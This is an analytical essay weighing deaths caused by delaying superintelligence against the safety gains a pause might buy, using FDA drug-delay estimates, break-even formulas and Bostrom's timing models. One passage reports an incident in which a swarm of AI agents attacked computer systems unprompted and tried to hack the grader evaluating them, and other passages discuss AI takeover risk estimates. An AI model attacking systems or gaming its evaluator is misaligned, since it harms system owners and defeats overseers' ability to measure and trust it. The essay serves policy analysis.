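Critics of the FDA were counting deaths from delay decades before anyone applied the method to AI. A 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe before selling it. Critics call the patients who died while the agency was deciding the "invisible graveyard", which The Daily Signal describes as people who would have lived if the process hadn't delayed their cure. The host of the Center for Humane Technology's interview reports hearing the same phrase from accelerationists today.

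The critics had a point about incentives. The Patriot Post (2011) quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in 1974, as saying that he couldn't find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug. Committees had often attacked it for approving one. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* distinguishes two kinds of error, approving a bad drug and withholding a good one, and argues that a policy can do great harm if officials pay attention only to the first. That seems right, and it is equally a reason for AI-risk advocates to quantify the harm a delay would cause.

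The economist Sam Peltzman made the first serious attempt in 1973. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2021) recounts his estimates that the law cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16, and that it hurt consumers about as much as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines. Critics replied that the slowdown had begun some months before the law took effect and that other countries had one too. Peltzman could partly answer them, because the number of new drugs fell 54% in the United States relative to Britain. But he measured benefits in money, and as Gieringer pointed out, people have often spent heavily on worthless medicines.

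Gieringer counted lives instead, reasoning that if a drug saves 1,000 people a year, delaying it by a year causes 1,000 deaths. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in various death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs. Their answers came to 50 to 102 fewer deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period, with the reduction growing by about two to four deaths each year. In a country of about 200 million, running one year behind would therefore mean 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 a decade. After allowing for approval times of 8 to 19 months and some doubt about tuberculosis, he estimated that 21,000 to 120,000 lives were lost per decade.

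He warned that the rule may overestimate the deaths from delay, because some benefits don't depend on the date of approval, and that it also leaves out non-fatal illness and drugs that never reached the market. He compared these deaths with three drug disasters abroad in the 1960s, including thalidomide, each of which could have caused as many as 10,000 casualties in the United States. He thought America had avoided them largely by luck. But if the FDA deserves the credit, the 30,000 casualties avoided would exceed the low end of his estimate for a decade of delay.

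Later writers have been less careful. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) cites Gieringer's estimate as "hundreds of thousands" of lives, but his range reaches that total only near its upper end and over about two decades.

Estimates of the deaths caused by a delay depend heavily on when the delay is taken to begin. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after researchers published a trial showing that it worked. Assuming the drug would save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, Gieringer estimated that those seven months caused 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. But there had been some evidence for drugs of this type since 1974, and counting from then he got 45,000 to 70,000. The Daily Signal uses a figure of up to 17,000 lives a year and gets as many as 100,000 deaths, 25 times Gieringer's lowest estimate. Doctors could also have prescribed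 propranolol, a similar drug already on sale in the United States, although Gieringer notes that they were usually reluctant to use a drug for something the FDA hadn't approved it for.

Critics also argue that approving a drug doesn't necessarily save lives. KevinMD's *The FDA's epic regulatory failure* (2015) describes a study in which 57% of the cancer drugs that the FDA had approved over five years either had unknown effects on survival or failed to show any gain. Approving drugs quickly can also kill people. ProPublica's *FDA Repays Industry by Rushing Risky Drugs to Market* reports that patients on Uloric, a gout drug, were 34% more likely to die of heart disease than patients on an alternative. Any count of the lives lost while waiting for good drugs should subtract the people whom bad drugs would have killed.

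The method works best when the treatment already exists and people are dying for lack of it. Mulligan finds that the faster approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". In that case, companies already had a product, people were dying of Covid every day, and governments were ready to distribute the vaccines. For timolol, there was at least a trial from which to estimate how many lives the drug would save. Most of the cures that people expect from superintelligence have no candidate drug, no trial data and no expected date. It's still reasonable to estimate their effects, but the error bars should be much wider than Gieringer's range of 21,000 to 120,000.

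### Blaming the delay for every death

The common error is to multiply the deaths from a disease by the length of the delay, without accounting for how many patients would take the drug and how many of them it would save. The Patriot Post (2014) did this with pirfenidone, a drug for the same lung disease that rentosertib treats. Pirfenidone had been available in Japan since 2008 and in Europe since 2011, but the FDA still hadn't approved it. The column claimed that a four-year delay had led to the deaths of 150,000 Americans from the disease. That would be right only if every patient had taken pirfenidone and it had saved them all.

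Pirfenidone, now a standard medicine for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, slows the disease but doesn't cure it. Patients in rentosertib's Chinese trial stayed on their standard medicines, and the placebo group still lost lung capacity within 12 weeks.

Sam Kazman, an FDA critic at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, did better with interleukin-2, a drug for kidney cancer that has spread. As The Patriot Post recounted in 2011, he assumed that the drug would have helped 10% of the people who would otherwise die, and estimated that the delay might have contributed to 3,000 early deaths. Blaming the delay for every death would have given 30,000. His 10% may have been wrong, but because he stated it, anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation with another number.

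The same goes for AI. Multiplying 62 million deaths a year by a two-year pause gives 124 million deaths, but this assumes that superintelligence would have been ready on the first day of the pause with a way to prevent every death, including those from car crashes, and that it would have reached everyone on Earth that same day.

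## What a delay would buy in safety

A delay can also save lives, because safety researchers might use the time to make a catastrophe less likely. The simplest way to compare the lives saved with the lives lost is to count heads. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so taking one percentage point off the catastrophe probability saves 82 million lives on average. If a year's delay really cost all 62 million lives, it would have to lower the probability by about 0.76 percentage points to save as many people as it lost. This is the break-even risk reduction:

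*break-even risk reduction = deaths caused by the delay ÷ people alive now*

The person arguing with Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted a slightly stricter test of about one percentage point a year. The two figures will move closer as the population ages. Barnett expects 74 million deaths a year by 2035, which would put the break-even at 0.9 points. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses 0.75 points. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, thinks the death rate in Bostrom's model is much too high. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average and face the same risk at every age, which gives everybody a 2.5% chance of dying each year. At that rate about 205 million people would die next year, more than three times the annual total implied by Bostrom's own daily count.

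The break-even reduction in risk is proportional to the number of deaths the delay causes. For a one-year delay, it is just under 0.1 percentage points on the middle assumptions used earlier, which gave 7.8 million deaths, and about 0.002 points, or one chance in 53,000, on the low assumptions. Barnett's ten-year pause lowers the risk by one point. In expectation, that saves far fewer lives than the pause loses if it causes 680 million deaths, but almost as many if it causes 85 million, the figure on the middle assumptions.

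The formula is a little too strict when the risk is high, because some of the people who die waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Suppose the catastrophe probability is *p* if companies launch now and *q* if they wait, *N* people are alive, and *D* of them die because of the delay. Launching now kills *pN* people on average. Waiting kills *D + q(N − D)*. The two are equal when

*p − q = (D ÷ N) × (1 − q)*

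So if a 50% chance of catastrophe would remain after a year's delay, the delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.38 percentage points. For risks of a few per cent, the correction makes little difference.

The size of the risk also limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If the probability of catastrophe is 2% and each year of delay means the full 62 million deaths, a delay of more than about two and a half years loses more people than it saves, even if it makes AI perfectly safe. At 20%, the limit is about 26 years. Carlsmith reasonably complains that some advocates talk as if restraint would be worthwhile at a risk of 1% or less, or want something like a formal proof of safety before anyone restarts, without asking how fast the risk is falling.

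In *The standard case for delaying AI* (2025), Barnett writes that delay seems rational for someone who puts the risk of extinction above 50%, and acceleration more sensible for someone who puts it below 15%. He is thinking partly of the much longer lives that AI might bring, which a head count leaves out. But the choice also depends on how quickly the risk falls during a delay. If a two-year delay reduced the risk from 15% to 10%, it would save about 410 million lives and lose at most 124 million.

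### What would researchers do with the time?

Amodei says the question was always what a delay would buy in safety. Calls for a pause go back to 2023, and he thinks they made little sense then because models couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking, so researchers had hardly anything dangerous to study. He compares it to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

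By September 2026 Amodei had two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, so capabilities were growing much faster. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and another AI company, Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

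Incidents like this also give researchers something to study. Amodei calls current models a "gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what goes wrong when people don't. He believes slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability, and researchers used that time to advance alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend).

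Amodei doesn't put a number on "greatly". A two-year delay would lose at most 124 million lives, so it would have to cut the risk by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many. If "greatly" means at least halving the risk, the delay would save more lives than it lost whenever the initial risk was above about 3%. The actual loss should be smaller, because he wants to slow progress rather than halt it.

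The weak point is that lessons from today's models may not apply to superintelligence. A method that keeps a present-day agent honest might fail on a system that could seize power if it tried, and nobody can safely test this in advance. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that current models misbehave in instructive ways, but it doesn't show that researchers can learn enough from them to control a far more capable system.

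Bostrom also expects researchers to learn most from real systems, but he means those nearly ready to launch as AGI. He predicts a "safety windfall" once such a system exists, because people can then probe it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up safety work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months and fast for about another year. It then returns to roughly its earlier rate for several years before becoming very slow. These rates are assumptions, though it's plausible that researchers would solve the easiest problems first.

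Amodei would therefore slow down now, whereas Bostrom would move quickly until the dangerous system exists and then pause briefly. If today's models closely resemble the dangerous ones, much of the windfall is already available and Amodei is right to slow down now. If they don't, a year's delay now would improve safety less than a year's delay later. Bostrom's pause would be harder to arrange, though, because it would have to come when every competitor had the most to gain by launching.

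### Would five years halve the risk?

In a forum exchange with Barnett, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, argued that a well-timed pause or slowdown of five years or less was feasible and could easily cut the risk by a huge amount, because the extra time would massively increase the total work on safety. He roughly estimated a factor of two and was sympathetic to higher figures.

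Barnett replied that this was probably their core disagreement. He doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, and acknowledged that he hadn't said much to justify this.

If AI would have prevented every death during a five-year delay, the delay would lose 310 million lives, so halving the risk would be worthwhile if it started above about 7%. On the middle assumptions, it would be worthwhile above about 1%. If Barnett is right that a delay would reduce the risk only by a tiny amount, then counting all 310 million deaths, it would not be worthwhile unless the starting risk were so high that most of the people who died waiting would have died anyway. Neither Barnett nor Greenblatt offered much evidence in the exchange, but Greenblatt described a mechanism. According to Amodei, the AI models available in 2023 were useless for safety research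 and those in 2026 are invaluable, so five years is a long time in this field.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimated the risk of an AI takeover under five levels of effort, from 7% with the most effort to 75% with almost none. He put the risk at 13% under his second-best plan, in which the United States uses a lead of one to three years for safety work. Charbel Raphael doubts that competition with China would leave that much time. He asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a more accurate figure, and it gave about 27%. Claude's figure is weak evidence, but it is still far below 75%.

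Time accounts for only part of the difference, because the better plans also involve more money, more researchers and more cooperative governments. The step from 13% to 7% is smaller. Those six points are worth about 490 million lives, which would offset roughly eight more years of delay if every death in those years were counted against it. But a takeover might not kill everyone, which Greenblatt has suggested could change the result by about a factor of two. If a takeover killed half of humanity on average, the same six points would offset only four years.

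AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a fairly detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who worked on the plan, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Daniel Kokotajlo, another member of the group, still expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments follow the plan, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

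At the full count of 62 million deaths a year, a ten-year delay would mean 620 million deaths. With 15% of the risk remaining, the plan breaks even if racing ahead carries a risk of about 21%. The true toll would probably be well below 620 million, because the plan would hold AI at about the level of top human experts, and such AI could do a great deal of medical research. The authors give the plan, or something like it, only a 5 to 20% chance of happening.

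### The case for a much longer halt

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a few years would be enough. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They believe that people at current levels of intelligence can't solve alignment, so giving today's researchers more time wouldn't help much. They suggest using the halt to make some people much more intelligent, perhaps by genetic engineering, and letting those people solve it.

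Carlsmith expects alignment research by enhanced humans to take more than a decade. Scientists would first have to learn how to enhance people, and then the enhanced people would have to come into existence and do the research at the speed of a biological brain. A computer emulation of a human brain could work faster, but he thinks the technology is quite far off, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. He thinks using AI systems as alignment researchers is a better bet, if people can make them safe enough to trust.

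At today's death rate, up to 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year halt. Judging by the number of deaths alone, someone who sees a 20% risk that launching superintelligence now would kill everyone should reject the halt, even if it would make superintelligence completely safe. For someone who puts the risk at 95%, the halt breaks even if it lowers the risk to about 93.5%, because nearly everyone who dies during those thirty years would otherwise have died at the launch. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to defend their near-certainty of disaster, which most people who worry about AI don't share.

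### How a pause could fail

These calculations all assume that a pause works as intended. Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and four of them matter most here.

A pause might come too early. If it seems to achieve nothing, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have helped. Amodei's view of 2023 suggests that this was once a serious danger. Carlsmith would avoid relying on a single pause. He would have developers show that each new level of capability is safe enough before they move to it, so that restraint tightens or loosens with the evidence.

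A pause might also drive the work into secret programmes or to less scrupulous countries. The AI 2040 plan tries to prevent this with what Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes as an arms control deal between the United States and China. Supporters of the plan say that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and that the equipment to inspect them would initially cost less than ten billion dollars. They argue that a covert project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

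Software is harder to police. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a rogue project with a tenth of the computing power of a leader who had stopped would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause because researchers need computers for their experiments, or AI might speed it up by doing the research. Carlsmith concludes that countries could probably keep a pause going for a few years but would struggle to do so for decades. He adds that the surveillance needed to be sure nobody was improving algorithms in secret would be frightening in itself.

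Carlsmith uses an example to answer the common objection that a rival will race ahead whatever anyone agrees. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too. But if the rival is going slowly, racing raises your own risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which is a strong reason not to. The agreement could therefore hold as long as each side believed both the risk estimates and the other side's promises, which would be difficult for two governments that distrust each other.

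A pause could also create what the literature calls a hardware "overhang". If chips and algorithms keep improving while nobody may train larger models, AI could leap ahead when the pause ends, and the world would have had no practice with the stages in between. Yudkowsky and Soares reply, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, that racing to avoid this would be suicidal because researchers are too far from a solution to alignment. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that the leap wouldn't happen. A better remedy is to limit the hardware as well, or to let capabilities keep growing slowly so that less of an overhang builds up.

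For anyone counting present lives, the most serious failure is a temporary pause that becomes permanent. Bostrom compares it to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off getting in. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors could have their own reasons for delay. If nobody found another route to the same cures, everyone now alive would eventually die without them. Each percentage point of probability that a pause becomes permanent therefore adds about 82 million expected deaths, more than a full year of delay would.

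History gives some support to both sides. Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) contrasts moratoria that ended, such as the 1974 one on recombinant DNA research, with others that may never end, such as those on human cloning. Demand for superintelligence would probably be higher than it has been for cloning, which makes a permanent ban less likely. Carlsmith doubts that humanity could hold back for ever even if it wanted to, and suggests that agreements could include expiry dates.

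These last two replies also show that the objections are in tension. If secret projects can overtake a pause within five years, the pause can't easily last forever, and a ban strict enough to last forever would have to stop those projects. A critic can reasonably worry about both possibilities but shouldn't count the full harm of both against the same pause.

### Pacing, pausing and banning

The accusation that delay would let too many people die is much stronger against some proposals than others. For four proposals, the table gives the maximum number of deaths during the delay that faster progress could have prevented, assuming today's death rate and that every death is preventable, along with the simple break-even.

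| Proposal | Lives it could cost | Risk reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pacing that puts cures back six months | 31 million | 0.4 points |
| A five-year pause | 310 million | 3.8 points |
| A ten-year slowdown | 620 million | 7.6 points |
| A ban that lasts thirty years | 1.9 billion | 23 points |

Pacing is the hardest form of delay to condemn. A small reduction in risk is enough to justify it, and it is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban because development never stops. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Some accelerationists might welcome the idea, which Rao (2026) sums up in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". However, a modest slowdown may not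 make AI much safer.

People would give up more under a fixed pause, but its supporters can at least say what they are asking people to give up. Carlsmith thinks the safety gains from a delay could quite easily outweigh the losses for a few years, though perhaps not for decades, because the first years would bring the largest gains. So someone can consistently support a three-year pause and oppose a thirty-year one. The charge of deathism is fair if supporters have no plan for the time, or if they would keep extending the pause after the gains had stopped.

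An open-ended ban is the most exposed to the charge. The longer it lasts, the more people die whom AI might have saved, and nobody can say in advance how many. To justify it, supporters need either a very high estimate of the risk, as Yudkowsky and Soares have, or a moral view that gives great weight to future people. Without one of these, they would be accepting an enormous number of deaths for too little in return.

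### Assuming the safety gain, or assuming there is none

People on both sides tend to make assumptions, without noticing, about the most uncertain number, which is how much a delay would reduce the risk. An advocate of delay says that researchers need more time and takes for granted that more time means much less risk. An accelerationist who counts only the deaths during a pause is in effect assuming that the pause would save nobody.

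Two people can agree that the probability of catastrophe is 10% and that a two-year pause would result in 124 million deaths, yet disagree about whether to pause only because they expect it to reduce the risk by different amounts. One expects the risk to fall to 6%, which would save about 330 million lives, while the other expects it to fall to 9.5%, which would save about 41 million.

It would help to ask both sides Amodei's old question about what researchers would do with the time. A good answer would name the experiments, the models researchers would run them on, and a result that would justify going ahead. Someone who expects no benefit should explain why two more years of work on the most revealing models yet built would teach researchers almost nothing.

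## Weighing years of life gained against years put at risk

Counting deaths gives each one equal weight, though by Nagel's reasoning people lose far more if they die just before a cure for ageing arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts years of life instead. He starts with a one-line test and then adds complications one at a time, several of which greatly change the answer.

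### Launch now or never

In the first test, people must either launch superintelligence today or give it up for good. Bostrom assumes that the average person would live another 40 years without it, since life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, new medicine lowers everybody's risk of death to about one in 1,400 a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

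Call the chance of failure *x*. Launching gives an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so it beats never launching when

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%. At a 90% risk, for example, launching still gives 140 years on average. That average combines a 10% chance that everybody gets about 1,400 years with a 90% chance that everybody gets none.

The limit depends heavily on how much people stand to gain. Bostrom calculates that it would be 33% if AI added only 20 years to people's lives, or 67% if life also became twice as good. He also assumes that everybody gets the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred got it and the rest lived the 40 more years they would have had anyway, the same calculation would put the limit at about 25%.

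Governments and companies that decline to launch today can still launch in five years, when the risk may be lower, so they don't face this choice. The test does show that a person who cares only about expected years of life should want superintelligence at some point, unless the risk is enormous and will never fall.

### Launch now or later

Bostrom's second model lets people choose the launch date. Until then, people now alive die at a yearly rate *m₀*, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5%, to match their 40 remaining years of life. After a successful launch, the rate drops to *m₁*, or 1/1,400. Safety research before launch lowers the probability of catastrophe from *p₀* to *p₀e^(−rt)* after *t* years. If the risk falls by a tenth each year (from 50% to 45%, then to 40.5%), *r* is about 0.105.

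A person's expected remaining years, if the launch comes at time *t*, are then

*E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) ÷ m₁*

The first part is ordinary life before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow. The total is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

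and then launch.

Suppose the risk today is 50% and falls by 10% a year. The formula gives 0.0243 ÷ 0.130, or about 19%, and the risk takes about 9.4 years to fall to that level. In the model, 21% of people alive today die during the wait. The others get an 81% chance of a good outcome instead of 50%, so waiting raises the average from 700 years to about 910.

The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 19%. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die during the year. About four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the loss would also be about two points. If the risk is only 10% today, it's already below the threshold and the best choice is to launch at once. Another year would lower the risk by one point, but more than 2% of people would die who would have survived a launch.

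This is nearly the same comparison as the break-even in the head count. The 1,400-year figure matters a great deal to the choice between launching now and never launching, but it hardly affects the best launch date, because everybody who reaches a successful launch gets the same 1,400 years. Even a billion years would shorten the wait in the 50% example only from 9.4 years to 9.1. One reader on LessWrong had complained that Bostrom could have chosen a billion and made immediate launch the answer almost everywhere.

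The table gives some of Bostrom's results for other starting points.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

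If progress in reducing the risk is very fast, only a short wait is justified because the work is soon done. If it is very slow, often no wait is justified, since people would die while the risk barely fell. The longest waits are justified when the risk is high and progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

The right-hand side of this table shows long delays, which may surprise readers who know the paper only as an argument for speed. Someone who puts the risk at 50%, and thinks research would lower it by 10% a year, should want to postpone superintelligence by more than nine years for the sake of people alive today alone. Greenblatt's rough guess that five years could halve the risk implies a reduction of about 13% a year, and the best delay would then be nearly nine years.

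Under the model, the best wait can be several decades. For someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares, who puts the risk at 99% and expects it to fall by only 1% a year, it is 35 years. At 95% it should be about 31 years. (Bostrom's table gives 14.3, but a reader who rebuilt the model found that this was a mistake, and Bostrom's formula does give 31.) So a person can accept every assumption in the model, count only people alive now and still ask for a long delay, which means that the request alone can't show that they value the living too little.

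### A death rate three times too high

The model also makes waiting look deadlier than it is because, as Carlsmith complained, its death rate of 2.5% a year is much too high. The actual rate is 0.76%. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged, so most of their deaths are decades away, but the model counts many of those deaths in the first years of a delay.

Using 0.76% in the same formula raises the best wait in the 50% example from 9.4 years to about 20, and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. When the risk starts at 10%, the best choice is now to wait nearly five years instead of launching at once.

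These are recalculations, not Bostrom's own results, and they go too far in the other direction, because at a constant death rate of 0.76% a year the average person would live another 130 years without any help from AI. In reality, the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age. If it starts at 0.76% and rises by a little under 4% a year, the average remaining life is back to about 40 years. The best wait is then about 15 years in the 50% example, with the risk down to about 10%, and about three and a half years if the risk starts at 10%.

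Carlsmith's complaint about the death rate therefore matters. Correcting this one input changes the recommendation from launching at once to waiting several years, for anyone who starts at a 10% risk and expects steady progress. The correction doesn't justify waiting for someone who thinks the risk is 2%, or that more time would achieve nothing.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next adjusts how much the years are worth. The table follows the 50% example, with the risk falling by 10% a year, and each row keeps the changes in the rows above it. The waiting times are Bostrom's own figures. All but the first of the limits for launching now or never come from putting his numbers into his formulas.

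| What the model includes | Limit, now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after AI is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| People dislike gambling with their lives | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Economists often discount the future, meaning that they value a benefit less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now is worth about a twentieth of a year today. This reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of 33, and the 40 years to 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the life people already have, so the limit for launching now or never drops from 97% to 44%. Whether anyone should discount years of life like this is debatable, since a year at the age of 200 may be just as good for the person living it.

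If life after AI is also better than life now, people have a reason to get there sooner. Bostrom measures this in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year by how good it is. Doubling the quality of life cuts the best wait to 6.7 years, and making life ten times as good cuts it to 4.1. But however good that life would be, waiting is still better in this example while the risk is above about 34%, because people also have more to lose.

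A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait. If life after AI is no better than life now, raising the rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If it's twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the better life.

The last row adds risk aversion. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. He therefore uses estimates from health economics to make each extra year worth somewhat less than the one before. The adjustment is mild. A person with 40 years left whose preferences matched his formula, and who didn't discount the future, would refuse a coin flip between immediate death and 80 years of life, but would accept it if winning gave them more than about 102 years. Many people would surely refuse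 that too, and a more cautious formula would give longer waits.

### Pausing late, and testing

The calculation so far assumes that the risk falls at a steady rate. In a more elaborate version, Bostrom puts numbers on the "safety windfall" he expects once a system is ready to launch. In one scenario, that system exists today, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

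If the risk starts at 50%, the best pause is now 1.3 years, after which the risk has fallen to 26%. Another year would lower it only to about 25%, which isn't worth the wait at Bostrom's death rate. It would be worth the wait at the actual death rate, at least if one simply counts lives, because the extra year would save about 1.3% of people and lose less than 0.6%. If the risk starts at 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years even in his version.

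Most of these pauses end exactly when he assumes progress slows down, after about four months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. If the fast period lasted three years instead of one, the best pause would also be longer. We can't learn from the model how long the fast period would last, and nobody has yet had such a system to study.

The windfall also gives people a reason to hurry before AGI is built. Suppose AGI is five years away at the normal pace and safety improves by 5% a year until then. At a starting risk of 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and then wait 1.3 years to launch it. The launch then comes 3.7 years before AGI would normally arrive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, the launch comes about two years after AGI would normally arrive.

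A lower death rate during the wait would also lengthen the best pause. If medicine brought everyone's death rate down to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause in the scenario with a system ready today and a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 at a lower discount rate. A reader on LessWrong objected that Bostrom shows what such a breakthrough would do without estimating how likely it is. The complaint is fair, given how thorough the paper is elsewhere. Bostrom replied that progress on longevity had been slow and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, but he did not estimate the odds of a breakthrough.

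His last addition is testing. People no longer know the risk, and at first think it equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. They run a test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. Even such weak tests are useful, sometimes by delaying launch and sometimes by allowing an earlier one. In one scenario, they move the average launch from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lower the risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, they bring it forward from 6.3 years to 4.2, with the risk slightly higher at 16.9%.

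The tests give a reason not to fix a launch date in advance. People launch early if a system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, but Bostrom notes that this only works if those in charge let the results change their minds. This approach is closer to Carlsmith's proposal, which calls for safety checks at each new level of capability, than to a race or a ten-year ban.

### When the prize is money

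Economists had already built models of this kind in which AI mainly makes people richer. Bostrom describes one by Charles Jones, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In it, a planner who wants the greatest total well-being decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small chance of extinction every year. As people get richer, extra money improves their lives less, while their lives become more valuable, so at some point it makes sense to switch the AI off.

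According to Bostrom, the best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. In a simple version of the problem, suppose the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance of extinction each year, and a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. The planner should stop once that ratio reaches ten, because the 1% chance of losing everything then cancels out the 10% rise in consumption.

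If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, the planner stops after 40 years. By then the chance that people have died out is about one in three, and if they survive, they are about 55 times richer. If the benefit of extra consumption shrinks faster, so that no amount of it could make life more than about a sixth better than today, the planner stops after four or five years, at a total risk of about 4%. The two planners face the same technology and danger, and disagree only about how much being very rich would improve people's lives.

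In Jones's model, as Bostrom reports it, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. In the second case above, even unlimited wealth would justify at most a 14% chance of death. If the same gamble also doubled people's remaining years, it would justify a chance of up to 57%. The limit rises because money can add only so much to each day, and a longer life adds more days.

So the case for taking large risks with AI depends mostly on its potential medical benefits. An accelerationist who expects AI to make people much richer, but not to help them live much longer, could justify only a far lower risk.

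### What the sums leave out

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent and says he was shocked to find Bostrom leaning towards it. He first objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today. Bostrom says this openly, but Häggström sees the statement as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom present reckless conclusions and then explain that they merely follow from a view he was examining.

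On LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't argue for this view as the correct one, or as the one he would endorse all things considered, but thought its implications worth working out. He pointed out that his earlier papers had explored what follows if future people count, and that philosophers work through assumptions like this all the time. That seems a reasonable defence of writing the paper, but it doesn't excuse repeating the results as advice without saying that they depend on this view.

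Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the paper sometimes leaves out the assumption that only existing people matter. In the conclusion, Bostrom calls surgery the right comparison and Russian roulette the wrong one, without stating that condition. Bostrom asked how the assumption could be more up front, since the full title ends with "Mundane Considerations for Existing People". Habryka answered that existing people care about the future of humanity, so a reader wouldn't guess from those words that the calculations exclude it. Bostrom did disclose the assumption in the title and abstract, but Habryka is right that a reader who skips to the conclusion could miss how much depends on it.

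A separate objection applies even if only living people count. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, wrote that QALYs leave out much of what people want, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, or just a world they can understand. Häggström similarly thinks that if you asked ordinary people what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would think you were crazy to ask, rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He has no survey to show this, but he may well be right.

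Bostrom answered each of Kulveit's examples. People may want a later launch for their children's sake, but they also care about their parents, who need an earlier one, and he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out. He thinks AI could help people understand the world by explaining things better, and notes that most people already don't understand how most technology works. He conceded that the wish for the world not to end needed a different analysis, which he had "lamely" set aside.

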